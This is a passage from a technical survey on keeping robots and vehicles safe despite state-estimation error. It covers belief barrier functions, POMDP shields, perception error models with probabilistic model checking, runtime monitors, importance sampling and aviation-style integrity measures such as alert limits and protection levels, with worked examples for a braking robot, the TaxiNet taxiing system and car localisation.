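A new reading can also change the belief abruptly. If it shows that the obstacle is closer than expected, h_b may drop below zero before the robot can respond. Vahs and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the probability of such a drop and show how much extra margin keeps that probability below a chosen level. They tested the method on a small drone in wind and under varying sensing conditions, where it was safer than a filter that used only the estimate.

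The calculation of these jumps assumes that sensor noise is the same everywhere. Walia and colleagues point out that this gives the wrong probabilities for a camera whose errors grow with distance, and they recalculate them for that case. They also replace the risk threshold with the average of the worst outcomes. For a 1% risk, this raises the multiplier z from 2.33 to 2.67.

A single bell curve poorly describes the possible positions of a pedestrian who may turn either way. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) instead represents a moving object by a set of sample positions, and its filter tolerates a stated amount of mismatch between the samples and the true distribution. In *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the sampling approach to an unknown and changing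 number of objects and test it on an underwater robot.

### Shields for POMDPs

A *shield* works like a safety filter, but for systems with a finite number of states and actions. It blocks actions that could break a safety rule. In a POMDP, the shield does not have the true state, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tracks every state that is possible given the past observations and actions. The shield allows only actions that are safe in all of those states. This method requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how probable they are.

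The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of states, so 20 states give more than a million lists. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces the problem by building smaller shields that limit how long the list can become. A shield that ignores probabilities is also very cautious, because a camera that is wrong once in a million readings counts the same as one that is wrong half the time.

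Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use probabilities but allow for error in estimating them from limited data. Suppose an engineer tests the door camera from the Chicago exercise 100 times on an open door and 100 times on a closed one, and it reports "open" 60 times for the open door and 20 times for the closed one. The 95% confidence intervals for the two rates are about 0.50 to 0.70 and 0.13 to 0.29. Starting from even odds, one "open" reading then gives a probability between 0.63 and 0.85 that the door is open, instead of exactly 0.75. If the robot may drive through only when this probability is at least 0.7, the shield blocks it because the lowest value, 0.63, is below that threshold. With 1,000 tests of each kind and the same proportions, the lowest value would be 0.72 and the shield would let the robot through.

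The method needs an exact model of how actions change the state. Its guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds only if the camera's true error rates lie within the intervals. Fog that makes the camera worse in every state can invalidate the intervals, though a new policy that visits different states does not. The version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest of the four test problems. A faster version based on sampling could handle larger models, but without the same guarantee.

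### Where the error bound comes from

Each of these methods relies on a supplied error bound, distribution or set of error rates, and is only as reliable as that information. When the parked cart rolled, the corridor filter's error grew to 0.48 m but its reported standard deviation stayed small, so a belief barrier function with a 1% risk would have subtracted only 0.07 m.

Error bounds can be calculated or measured. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, use software that analyses a neural network to calculate how far its state estimate could move if the input changed by a limited amount. The result is guaranteed, but only for the changes the designer has included. In the robot-dog trials, the team set the bound to cover the offset they had added and the drift they had already measured, but the drift might be larger on a more slippery floor. A protection level, which is an error bound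 with a stated small probability of being exceeded during operation, could also supply ε.

If designers choose a very large bound for safety, the braking robot may stop so early that it never gets through a narrow corridor. If the bound suddenly grows because readings are missing, the worst possible state may already be unsafe, and then no action satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues note that designers often let the filter violate the condition at a heavy penalty in such cases. The robot then always has a command to carry out, but it has no safety guarantee while the violation lasts.

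## Calculating accident probability from estimation error

A safety filter needs a bound on the estimation error, but an operator also needs to know how often the robot is likely to crash. Counting crashes in physical tests works only if they are fairly common. To show with 95% confidence that the braking robot collides in fewer than one in a million approaches, an engineer would need about three million approaches without a collision. Estimation errors are far more common than collisions, so engineers measure the errors and calculate the accident probability from them:

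1. Record the estimates alongside the true values, and group the errors by operating condition, such as distance, lighting and speed.
2. Fit a *perception error model*, a statistical description of how the estimates differ from the truth.
3. Combine this model with the dynamics and the policy in a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another.
4. Compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state.
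5. Add confidence intervals, because the error rates come from a limited number of tests.

### Fitting the error model

The simplest error model is a table of how often each error occurred in each condition. With many conditions, a small neural network can replace the table. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) uses an obstacle detector trained on photographs of real traffic, and trains a second network to predict whether the detector would find a given vehicle. The second network's input is 14 numbers that describe the vehicle's type, position and angle, and how much of it is hidden. In a driving simulator, this network replaces both the camera and the detector, so the simulator doesn't need to produce realistic images.

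When comparing a vehicle that the detector had found with one it had missed, the error model assigned the higher detection probability to the found vehicle 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model therefore leaves much of the variation unexplained, and its 14 inputs include neither the weather nor the time of day. It covers only missed vehicles, not false detections.

### Three missed frames

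Suppose the braking robot's detector misses the obstacle in 1% of frames. The robot moves at 2 m/s and takes 20 frames a second, so each frame missed at the braking threshold delays braking by 0.1 m. The 0.15 s sensor delay has already reduced the safety margin to 0.20 m, so two missed frames in a row use it up and a third causes a collision.

If the misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But the cause of a miss, such as low sun or a shiny surface, is usually still there a twentieth of a second later. If the probability of a miss right after another miss is 0.9, the probability of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81%, about 8,000 times higher. The detector finds the obstacle in 99% of frames in both cases, but with 1,000 approaches a day, the robot would collide about once in three years if misses are independent and about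 eight times a day if they are correlated in this way.

| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Collisions per approach |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.25% |
| 0.9 | 0.81% |

Persistent misses also reduce the benefit of a better detector. Halving the miss rate cuts collisions to one eighth if misses are independent, but only to one half if their persistence stays at 0.9.

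An engineer can measure persistence by keeping the test frames in order and counting how many misses follow another miss. A test on shuffled images loses this information. Persistence also makes the measured miss rate less certain. If 100,000 frames contain 1,000 independent misses, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 0.94% to 1.06%. If the misses come in runs that average ten frames, the data contain only about 100 separate runs, and the interval widens to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

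### Solving the Markov chain

To include persistence, the states of the Markov chain must record whether the detector missed the previous frame. Let x₀, x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of a collision after zero, one and two missed frames at the threshold. A detection makes the robot brake safely, and a third miss causes a collision, so

x₂ = 0.9

x₁ = 0.9 × x₂ = 0.81

x₀ = 0.01 × x₁ = 0.0081

For a larger chain, the same reasoning gives one equation per state:

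xₛ = Σₛ′ P(s, s′) xₛ′

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′. The value of x is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for any state from which the robot can no longer reach one.

A *probabilistic model checker* is software that builds and solves these equations. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys 25 years of its use on systems including airbags, pacemakers and satellites. PRISM and Storm are two widely used model checkers. Unlike a simulation, they account for every possible path through the chain, including very rare ones. They can also handle choices with no known probability, such as which way a pedestrian will turn, by calculating the result for the worst choice.

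### An aircraft on a taxiway

In 2023, a team from NASA, Boeing and several universities applied this method to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, divided the position into five bands and the heading into three, then compared TaxiNet's estimates with the truth for 11,108 images. These are the results for the heading:

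| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The controller is a small table that selects straight on, left or right for each combination of estimated position and heading. The aircraft fails if it moves more than 8 m from the centre line or turns more than 35° away from it.

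The first two steps of the published model can be worked out by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead should keep going straight, but estimation errors make it turn right with probability 0.266 and left with probability 0.121. After a right turn, it turns right again and exceeds the heading limit with probability 0.037, nearly always because TaxiNet mistakes a right heading for a left one. The probability of exceeding the limit within two steps is therefore about 0.266 × 0.037, or 1%. PRISM analyses a 30-step run in less than a tenth of a second.

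The team also added a runtime check that rejects an image if TaxiNet's internal values match patterns associated with large errors. The system then takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. About 82% of the images passed, and TaxiNet's heading accuracy on them was 76%, compared with 70% for all images. In the two-step calculation, the check reduces the probability of exceeding the heading limit from 1.0% to 0.4%. The calculated probability of ten consecutive rejections is only about three in 100 million because the model assumes that rejections are independent. But if low sun causes the rejections, all ten images could be rejected.

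The analysis assumes that the test images are representative of those the aircraft will encounter, that the mix of conditions does not change, and that the position and heading errors are independent. To allow for the limited number of images, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals with a separate program, which could not complete more than four steps in two hours.

To get that far, they also had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced an estimate of "right", but the true rate could be as high as 0.14% (with 95% confidence). This error matters because an aircraft already pointing left can respond to it by turning further left, past the limit.

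### Allowing for limited data

An obvious objection to all such calculations is that an error model is valid only where somebody has measured the errors. Part of the answer is to replace each error rate with a range wide enough to allow for the gaps in the data. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, do this in three steps. Suppose the braking robot's engineer has 20,000 test frames:

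1. Divide the distances to the obstacle into bins. With 20 bins of 1,000 frames each, one bin might contain 10 misses.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for each bin. For all 20 intervals to be correct with 95% confidence, each needs a confidence level of 99.75%. The interval for this bin is then about 0.3% to 2.4%.
3. Widen the interval, because the miss rate can vary within a bin. The method fits a smooth curve to all the data and adds the amount by which the curve changes across the bin. If that is 0.5 percentage points, the final range is 0% to 2.9%.

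The model checker then searches these ranges for the values that make an accident most likely. If a collision requires three independent misses, a miss rate of 2.9% gives 24 collisions per million approaches instead of one.

The team tested the method on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. They recorded 181,000 camera images during 500 drives at 6 m/s, then ran 500 braking tests from 20 m/s. The car failed to stop in time in 330 of them, so the true probability of a safe stop was between 30% and 38% (95% confidence interval). The method's calculated range contained this whole interval for every bin width tested. An older method that used the measured rates directly never produced a range containing the true value. However, the new method's ranges can be too broad to be useful when the bins are wide.

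The guarantee requires the fitted curve to vary at least as much as the true detection rate does within each bin, and detections to be independent once the car's state is known. The 181,000 images came from only 500 drives, about 360 per drive, and neighbouring images look much alike. The confidence intervals are calculated as if each image were a separate test, so they may be too narrow.

### Allowing for changing conditions

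Wider ranges don't help if the lighting changes and the detector becomes much worse. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested TaxiNet separately on bright and dark images. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The team built an error model for each condition and calculated the probability of failure over two periods of 20 steps. They took the worst case over all starts in which the aircraft was at least 90% likely to be centred and pointing straight ahead.

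| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% |

The single model overestimates the risk in bright light tenfold and underestimates it in the dark by nearly half. In effect, it chooses the lighting at random again at every step, which is the same mistake as treating persistent misses as independent.

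A designer often cannot predict the order of the conditions, so Watson and colleagues also derived a bound that holds for any order. Suppose the probability of failure in one period is at most ε for every starting distribution in some set. Suppose also that an aircraft that survives the period always ends with a distribution in the same set. Then the probability of failure over k periods is at most

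1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For any mixture of bright and dark periods, Watson and colleagues proved this with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 84% on the accident probability after five periods. If every period is bright, ε can be 0.01, and the bound after ten periods is 9.6%. The calculation is fast because the computer summarizes each condition once and then combines the summaries. They warn against taking the exact percentages too seriously, since the model of the aircraft is very coarse.

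A designer can still use such results to decide where to let a machine operate. In the same study, a simulated race car failed in up to 33.8% of runs with four left turns but in at most 6.9% with four right turns. The designer could restrict the car to clockwise tracks until it handles left turns better.

Neither wider ranges nor separate models cover a condition that nobody has measured, such as fog on a taxiway when all the test images show clear weather. Suppose 1% of the braking robot's approaches take place in such conditions. Without assumptions about the robot's errors there, the engineer has to allow for a collision on every one of those approaches. The upper bound on the overall collision rate is then about 1%, even if the calculated rate everywhere else is one in a million. To lower the bound, the engineer has to test the robot in those conditions or keep it out of them.

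A new policy can also create conditions in which the estimation errors were not measured. If retraining makes a drone turn more sharply, its images blur more and its estimation errors grow, even though the camera and the surroundings are the same. Grouping the errors by speed and turning rate helps if the test data include the new values. Otherwise the engineer has to record the errors again with the new policy in control.

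### A warning during operation

An engineer can also calculate the risk from every possible state in advance and store the results on the robot. Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, built a runtime monitor in this way. Their model is a *probabilistic automaton*, which resembles a Markov chain but also allows choices without known probabilities. It includes the state estimator as well as the sensor, the controller and the dynamics. For each state s and command u, the model checker calculates G(s, u), the lowest probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps. During operation, the monitor averages these values over the current belief b:

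probability of staying safe = Σₛ b(s) G(s, u)

Suppose the braking robot's belief assigns probability 0.7 to a distance where G is 0.99 and 0.3 to a shorter distance where G is 0.60. The weighted average of G is about 0.87, so the software could slow the robot down if its minimum is 0.95. A monitor that used only the more likely distance would calculate 0.99 and give no warning.

The team tested the monitor on two simulated water tanks that must neither run dry nor overflow. The level sensors were noisy and sometimes wrongly read completely empty or full. Of 500 runs, 74 ended in failure. The monitor's predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.3 percentage points when it used the whole belief and 1.6 points when it used only the best estimate.

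The team proved that the monitor does not overestimate safety if the automaton never overestimates the probability of staying safe from any state and the estimator's belief is credible. The first condition is hard to guarantee because the automaton's error probabilities come from simulated runs and describe average behaviour. They also come from a single overall distribution, although a filter's errors usually carry over from one step to the next.

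The other difficulty is the number of cases to check. The two tanks have 51,005 combinations of water levels and commands, and checking them all took about 24 hours on a large server. A third tank would raise the number to more than five million. During operation, however, the monitor only looks up and averages values, which takes very little computation.

### Simulating rare accidents

Deep reinforcement learning policies usually have too many inputs for a complete table of states. If a drone's state has 12 components and the engineer divides each into only ten bands, the chain has a trillion states. A policy with a learned memory adds even more, because the state must also include the numbers in its memory, which affect its next action.

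A simulation doesn't need the table because it only has to run the policy, however large the policy is. But ordinary simulation needs far too many runs to measure rare accidents. *Importance sampling* makes errors more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. For the braking robot with independent misses, an engineer could raise the simulated miss rate from 1% to 50%, so that one run in eight ends in a collision. Each of the three missed frames is then 50 times too common, so each collision is given a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. Multiplying this weight by one eighth gives the correct probability, one in a million. A thousand such runs give a standard error of about 8% of the estimate, and ordinary simulation would need about 140 million runs to match it.

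The engineer has to choose carefully where to add the errors. Innes and Ramamoorthy simulated a car that follows another at 70 km/h and must brake when that car brakes. In 10,000 ordinary simulations, it never crashed. When they made the detector miss half of all frames, the car crashed in 77 of 100 runs, but the estimated crash probability was about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The estimate was far too low because most of the added misses occurred where they did not affect the outcome, and each one still reduced the weight of the crash.

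Their own method adjusts the miss rate at each distance after each of ten rounds of 100 simulations, to make dangerous runs more common. It left the detector almost unchanged at long range and added misses only where failing to brake would cause a crash. In the final 100 runs, the car crashed 52 times, and the estimated crash probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error of 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

This estimate of the crash rate is unrealistically low because the calculation multiplies the miss probabilities of successive frames, which assumes that misses are independent once the 14 inputs are known. If one vehicle in a million has a shape or colour that the detector never recognizes, the true crash rate is at least 200 million times higher than the estimate. The sampling method would also work with a more realistic model in which errors persist across frames. It suits deep policies too, but when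 a policy can fail in several ways, the method can concentrate on one kind of failure and overlook others.

Grouping states by risk also keeps the calculation small. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang ran a learned navigation policy with noisy distance sensors and sorted each moment by the distance to the nearest obstacle. One state might cover distances above 3 m, another 2 to 3 m, and so on down to a crash. They counted the transitions between these states and analysed the resulting chain with PRISM. The chain can be used to calculate how often the robot crashes and how soon it recovers from a risky position.

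This chain has only a few states, however large the policy is. But distance alone is not a Markov state, because it leaves out the robot's speed and direction. The crash probability is also estimated by counting crashes, so estimating it still takes many runs when crashes are rare.

### Proving that a starting position is safe

*Reachability analysis* calculates a region that contains every state a robot could reach from a given range of starting states. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, applied it to an underwater robot with a deep reinforcement learning policy that had to dock in a cage. Their method has four steps:

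1. Take an observed starting position and include every true position within the limit on the observation error.
2. Pass this whole range through the policy network to get a range of possible actions, and use the dynamics to calculate the range of next states.
3. Repeat until the end of the run. If the range never touches the cage walls, every run from that start is safe.
4. Repeat this for many starting positions, and weight each result by how often the robot starts there.

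Suppose a robot starts in open water 70% of the time, near the cage 25% of the time and beside a wall 5% of the time. If the analysis proves the first two starts safe but not the third, the calculated failure probability is 5%. The true probability may be much lower, because a range that touches a wall means only that the method could not rule out a collision. The method also ignores how likely each error is, as the worst-case adversary does. It therefore counts a start as a failure even if only a very rare error could cause a collision.

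The calculated ranges tend to grow at every step, because the method has to round outwards to include every possible state. With an existing tool, they grew so fast that almost every starting position looked unsafe. Dong and colleagues produced tighter ranges and cut the average computing time from 129 to 7 seconds. In a test with 500 starting positions, their method still gave a higher failure probability than ordinary simulation. The policy was also rather unsafe, which they attribute to a reward that favoured fast docking over safety.

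This is the only method here that can prove a deep policy safe from a given starting position. The proof requires a complete model of the robot's dynamics and a correct limit on the observation error. Dong and colleagues say that larger systems remain a challenge. The overall failure probability is still an estimate, because it comes from a sample of starting positions.

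## Setting limits on estimation error

An accident probability calculated in advance is an average over many approaches. During any one approach, the robot also has to decide whether its current distance estimate is good enough to use. Pilots descending through cloud on satellite navigation have the same problem, because they cannot tell whether the displayed height is wrong by 3 m or by 300 m. Aviation engineers solved it by comparing the largest error the landing can tolerate with a bound on the receiver's current error.

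### Alert limits and protection levels

The general name for what they wanted is *integrity*. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) defines it as the trust that users can place in a navigation system's information, including timely warnings when they should not use it. Five quantities make this precise:

- The *alert limit* is the largest estimation error that a given operation can tolerate.
- The *protection level* is a bound, computed during operation, that the error exceeds only with a stated small probability.
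- The *time to alert* is the longest permitted delay between the error passing the alert limit and the warning.
- The *integrity risk* is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit while the estimate is still in use and no timely warning comes.
- *Availability* is the share of the time during which the protection level stays within the alert limit.

*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on satellite navigation, gives the values for a common type of landing approach. The alert limit is 35 m vertically and 40 m horizontally, the time to alert is 6 seconds, and the integrity risk must stay below 2 in 10 million per approach. Under a separate accuracy requirement, 95% of height errors must be below 4 m. The vertical alert limit is almost nine times as large because it concerns very rare errors.

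The decision rule is short. The receiver computes the protection level, and the pilot may use the position as long as that level is within the alert limit. Otherwise the receiver gives a warning and the pilot changes to another procedure, much as a robot would switch to a fallback. The rule does not involve the true error, since nobody knows it. For a robot with an alert limit of 0.50 m, the possible outcomes include these:

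| Protection level | True error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 m | 0.30 m | Normal use |
| 0.40 m | 0.45 m | The bound is wrong, but the robot is still safe (*misleading information*) |
| 0.40 m | 0.60 m | The robot is in danger and has no warning (*hazardously misleading information*) |
| 0.83 m | 0.60 m | Justified warning |
| 0.83 m | 0.10 m | Unnecessary warning |

A designer could avoid the dangerous third case by always reporting a very large protection level, but then nobody could use the system. Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset (2006), in *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO*, recall that experts at the International Civil Aviation Organization debated at length how to keep users safe without losing too much availability.

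### The braking robot's protection level

The simplest protection level adds a limit on the bias to a multiple of the standard deviation:

protection level = bias limit + K × standard deviation

The multiple K depends on the accepted risk. Suppose the braking robot's error may exceed its protection level in at most 1 in 100,000 approaches. Only overestimates of the distance are dangerous, so K is 4.26, the point that a Gaussian variable exceeds with that probability. (Aviation counts height errors in both directions and often accepts less risk. The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), which develops reference methods for aircraft receivers, uses 5.33 for a risk of 1 in 10 million.)

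As before, the robot's errors are a sensor delay of 0.15 s, a possible mounting offset of 0.10 m, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. The policy brakes at an estimated 1.5 m, so the alert limit is 1.5 m minus the stopping distance.

| | At 2 m/s | At 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 1.00 m | 0.25 m |
| **Alert limit** | **0.50 m** | **1.25 m** |
| Error from the delay | 0.30 m | 0.15 m |
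| Limit on the offset | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Noise, 4.26 × 0.10 m | 0.43 m | 0.43 m |
| **Protection level** | **0.83 m** | **0.68 m** |

At 2 m/s the protection level is above the alert limit, so the robot must not rely on the estimate. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the same errors caused a collision in 15.9% of approaches. The rule allows speeds up to about 1.7 m/s, so the robot may proceed at 1 m/s.

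Engineers can also use the table to decide what to repair. If the software subtracts the distance driven since each measurement, the protection level for a stationary obstacle at 2 m/s falls to 0.53 m, which is still slightly too high. Measuring the mounting offset and correcting for it as well lowers the level to 0.43 m, and the robot can then drive at full speed.

The multiple of 4.26 is right only if one error lasts for the whole approach. If the approach involves 20 independent errors and any one of them could cause an accident, each may exceed the bound only once in 2 million times, which raises K to 4.89.

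It also assumes that the errors still follow a bell curve more than four standard deviations from the centre. A thousand test approaches would probably contain no errors that large, so there is almost no data to check this. Aviation engineers therefore use a wider bell curve that is meant to overstate the chance of large errors, which reduces availability. In worldwide simulations using GPS alone, *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (2025) compared the vertical protection levels that each location exceeds only 0.5% of the time. At most locations, these were above 50 m with the standard method and below 45 m with a method that matched the unusual error distribution more closely. Neither result meets the 35 m limit, but the second would allow a less demanding approach with a limit of 50 m.

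### Allowing for faults

A standard deviation describes ordinary errors and does not account for a broken sensor. *Advanced RAIM* illustrates this with two measurements of the same position, each with a standard deviation of 1. If they read 0 and 10, the best estimate is their average, 5, with a calculated standard deviation of 0.71. The standard deviation would also be 0.71 if both sensors had read 5. But two healthy sensors would almost never differ by 10, so at least one is probably faulty.

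The chapter's method, called *solution separation*, uses such disagreements to limit the harm that a fault can do:

1. List the possible faults and give each a probability, pₖ.
2. Compute the estimate from all the sensors, and again without the sensors that each fault would affect.
3. If the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, Tₖ, give a warning.
4. If they don't, the error of the full estimate is at most Tₖ plus the error of the estimate that leaves out the faulty sensors.

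The protection level, PL, is then the solution of

2Q((PL − b₀)/σ₀) + Σₖ pₖ Q((PL − Tₖ − bₖ)/σₖ) = allowed risk

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. The limits on bias, b₀ and bₖ, and the standard deviations, σ₀ and σₖ, belong to the full estimate and to the estimate without the suspect sensors. The first term covers normal operation and the sum covers the faults. The engineer first subtracts from the allowed risk the probability of any faults that the method does not monitor.

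Suppose the braking robot averages two rangefinders, and each develops a fault in 1 in 1,000 approaches. This example ignores the delay and the mounting offset. Without faults, the average has a standard deviation of 0.071 m, and the protection level is 4.26 × 0.071 = 0.30 m. The alarm described earlier goes off when the readings differ by more than 0.42 m, so an undetected fault can move the average at most 0.21 m from the healthy reading. A fault occurs in 2 in 1,000 approaches, so the allowed risk permits the healthy reading to be more than 0.26 m too long in 1 in 200 of those. The protection level is therefore 0.21 + 0.26 = 0.47 m, over 50% larger than without faults.

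This works only if one sensor stays free of faults. If low sun added the same offset to both sensors in 1 in 10,000 approaches, the risk would be ten times the allowed amount, and no protection level could satisfy the equation. The engineer would have to add a different type of sensor or keep the robot out of low sun. Satellites can share faults too. According to *Advanced RAIM*, the Russian system GLONASS has had two faults that affected many satellites at once. Such faults can shift a receiver's position while all the measurements remain consistent with each other, which is a reason to use satellites from more than one system.

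Engineers also have to test that a protection level is correct. *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026) describes the tests for a forthcoming aviation standard. Checking a risk of 1 in 10 million per hour directly would take more than 300 million simulated hours. Because almost all the risk comes from faults, the testers put a fault into every simulated hour and raise the permitted failure rate correspondingly, to 8.3 in 100,000. This reduces the number of trials needed to about 380,000. A receiver that only just meets the requirement should fail about 32 of them, and one with twice the risk about 63. The threshold between passing and failing the test is 45 failures. In each trial the fault grows gradually, so it passes through the size that is hardest to detect. The result still depends on the assumed fault probabilities, which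 these trials do not check.

### Robots that mistake one landmark for another

Indoor robots and many cars find their position by matching lidar readings to landmarks on a map, and a wrong match is a fault of this kind. In *Local Nearest Neighbor Integrity Risk Evaluation for Robot Navigation*, Duenas Arana, Joerger and Spenko simulated a car-like robot on a straight path between two rows of landmarks. For the first 430 m, neighbouring landmarks were 30 m apart. After that, the spacing across the path shrank to 5 m, and the robot began to confuse them. Eventually its estimated sideways position was wrong by about 5 m, enough for a self-driving car to misjudge which lane it was in. The error lasted some ten seconds, during which three times the standard deviation the robot reported barely reached 1 m.

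The team's method calculates a lower limit on the probability that every match so far is correct. It then assumes that any wrong match pushes the error past the alert limit of 1 m. The resulting integrity risk stayed below the required 1 in 10 million among the widely spaced landmarks and rose above it when the robot reached the closely spaced ones, more than a minute before the 5 m error. The method is cautious, because many wrong matches do little harm. It also multiplies the probabilities of correct matching over time, so the risk from past mismatches never falls during a run.

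How cautious a method is affects how often a robot can operate. Abdul Hafez and colleagues compared two monitors on recorded data from a car that drove around a university campus and used lamp posts and tree trunks as landmarks. The sideways alert limit was 0.5 m and the required integrity risk was again 1 in 10 million. The car met the requirement 92% of the time with solution separation and 85% of the time with a monitor that combines all the disagreements into a single number. Both monitors used the same data, so the difference came entirely from how tightly each could bound the risk. In simulations with many landmarks in view, the single-number monitor gave the tighter bound.

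### Limits for cars

For a car, a natural requirement is that it should always know which lane it is in. Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, a study from Ford, turned this into numbers. They began with the permitted risk:

1. The target is 2 fatal crashes per 10 billion miles, roughly the record of US commercial aviation.
2. About 1 failure in 100 leads to a fatal crash, so the car may have 2 failures per 100 million miles.
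3. Half of these go to the vehicle's mechanical and electrical parts and half to the automated driver, which leaves 1 per 100 million miles for each.
4. Positioning gets a tenth of the automated driver's share, or 1 failure per billion miles.
5. At speeds between 10 and 85 mph, this is roughly 1 failure per 100 million hours.

The alert limit comes from the size of the road. A US freeway lane is 3.6 m wide and a large passenger car is 2.1 m wide, which leaves 0.75 m on each side. Bends reduce this to 0.72 m, because a long car cuts across the curve. A heading error of 1.5° swings the ends of the car sideways and uses up another 0.15 m, so 0.57 m remains for the error in sideways position. The same method gives these limits for large passenger cars:

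| | Freeway: alert limit | Freeway: 95% accuracy | Local road: alert limit | Local road: 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 0.57 m | 0.20 m | 0.29 m | 0.10 m |
| Lengthways | 1.40 m | 0.48 m | 0.29 m | 0.10 m |
| Vertical | 1.30 m | 0.43 m | 1.40 m | 0.48 m |
| Heading | 1.50° | 0.51° | 0.50° | 0.17° |

Local roads need more accurate positions despite the lower speeds, because they are narrower and have sharper bends. The vertical limit is set so that position estimates can distinguish the levels of a multi-storey interchange.

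Some steps in the derivation are rough. Reid and colleagues describe the target as a hundredfold improvement in safety, but their own figures give about fiftyfold. The ratio of 1 fatal crash to 100 failures comes from crashes reported to the police, and many minor crashes go unreported. These inaccuracies have little effect on the result if positioning errors are Gaussian. A permitted risk ten times smaller would tighten the required sideways accuracy on freeways only from 0.20 m to 0.18 m. If the errors have heavier tails, however, a car could easily meet the 95% figure and still exceed the alert limit far too often.

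Reid and colleagues add that road tests alone cannot prove such a low failure rate. Showing it with 95% confidence would require 1,000 cars to drive day and night for about 34 years without a failure.

The same terms have since spread to other positioning systems. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the international standards for mobile phone networks now include an integrity framework. It also cites a requirement for locating pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, with an alert limit of 0.4 m and a time to alert of 1 second. The braking robot travels 2 m in a second, so it would need a warning much sooner.

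In *Beyond Dead Reckoning*, Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues (2026) propose a rule with three modes for road tunnels, where satellite signals disappear. The system runs normally while the protection level, its bound on estimation error, is within the alert limit and all checks pass. It reports degraded service when the protection level is too high or too few sensors are working, and switches to a fallback when it may be tracking the wrong vehicle or the bound is invalid. They call the bound a "candidate" until tests have shown how often errors exceed it. Such tests matter especially for learned estimators, whose average error can look acceptable even when rare large errors exceed the stated bound.

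### Integrity and credibility

A protection level is only as good as the error model behind it. In October 2026, Yan and colleagues separated two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the evidence and the model justify a reported uncertainty or risk (credibility), and whether the integrity risk is low enough for a particular operation (integrity). They illustrate the difference with three hypothetical scenarios, which translate readily to the braking robot:

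- **A large error with a timely warning.** Fog makes the distance estimates much worse. The estimator detects this and reports a larger uncertainty, the protection level rises above the alert limit, and the robot stops using the estimate in time. Accuracy is poor, but the reported uncertainty can still be credible, and the robot has avoided the hazard.
- **A small error with a false uncertainty.** The current estimate is almost perfect. But the software treats two sensors as independent when they share a source of error, so the reported uncertainty is too small. Independent tests can show that it is not credible even though nothing dangerous has happened.
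- **A large error without a warning.** The error exceeds the alert limit, the robot carries on, and no warning comes in time. The cause may be a fault that the designers left out. It may also be the small risk that they had correctly calculated and accepted.

After an event of the last kind, Yan and colleagues recommend an investigation, but they note that one event does not prove that the risk exceeds the requirement. How strongly it counts against the claimed risk depends on when it happens. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000 per approach, a robot has only a 1% chance of such an event in its first 1,000 approaches, so an early one is strong evidence that the model is wrong. Over 100,000 approaches, the engineer should expect about one event.

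Because consistency tests miss constant offsets, an engineer needs evidence for the bias limit and the fault probabilities from outside the estimator.

### Finding the alert limit of a learned policy

The position error a car can tolerate depends on how accurately its software steers, as well as on the width of the lane. The limits of Reid and colleagues apply only to a car that stays exactly in the middle of its lane. If the car wanders 0.2 m from the middle, a sideways limit of 0.57 m falls to 0.37 m. Aviation allows for imperfect steering by dividing the total permitted error. For horizontal guidance, the WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup typically allocates half to navigation error and the rest to deviations from the intended path.

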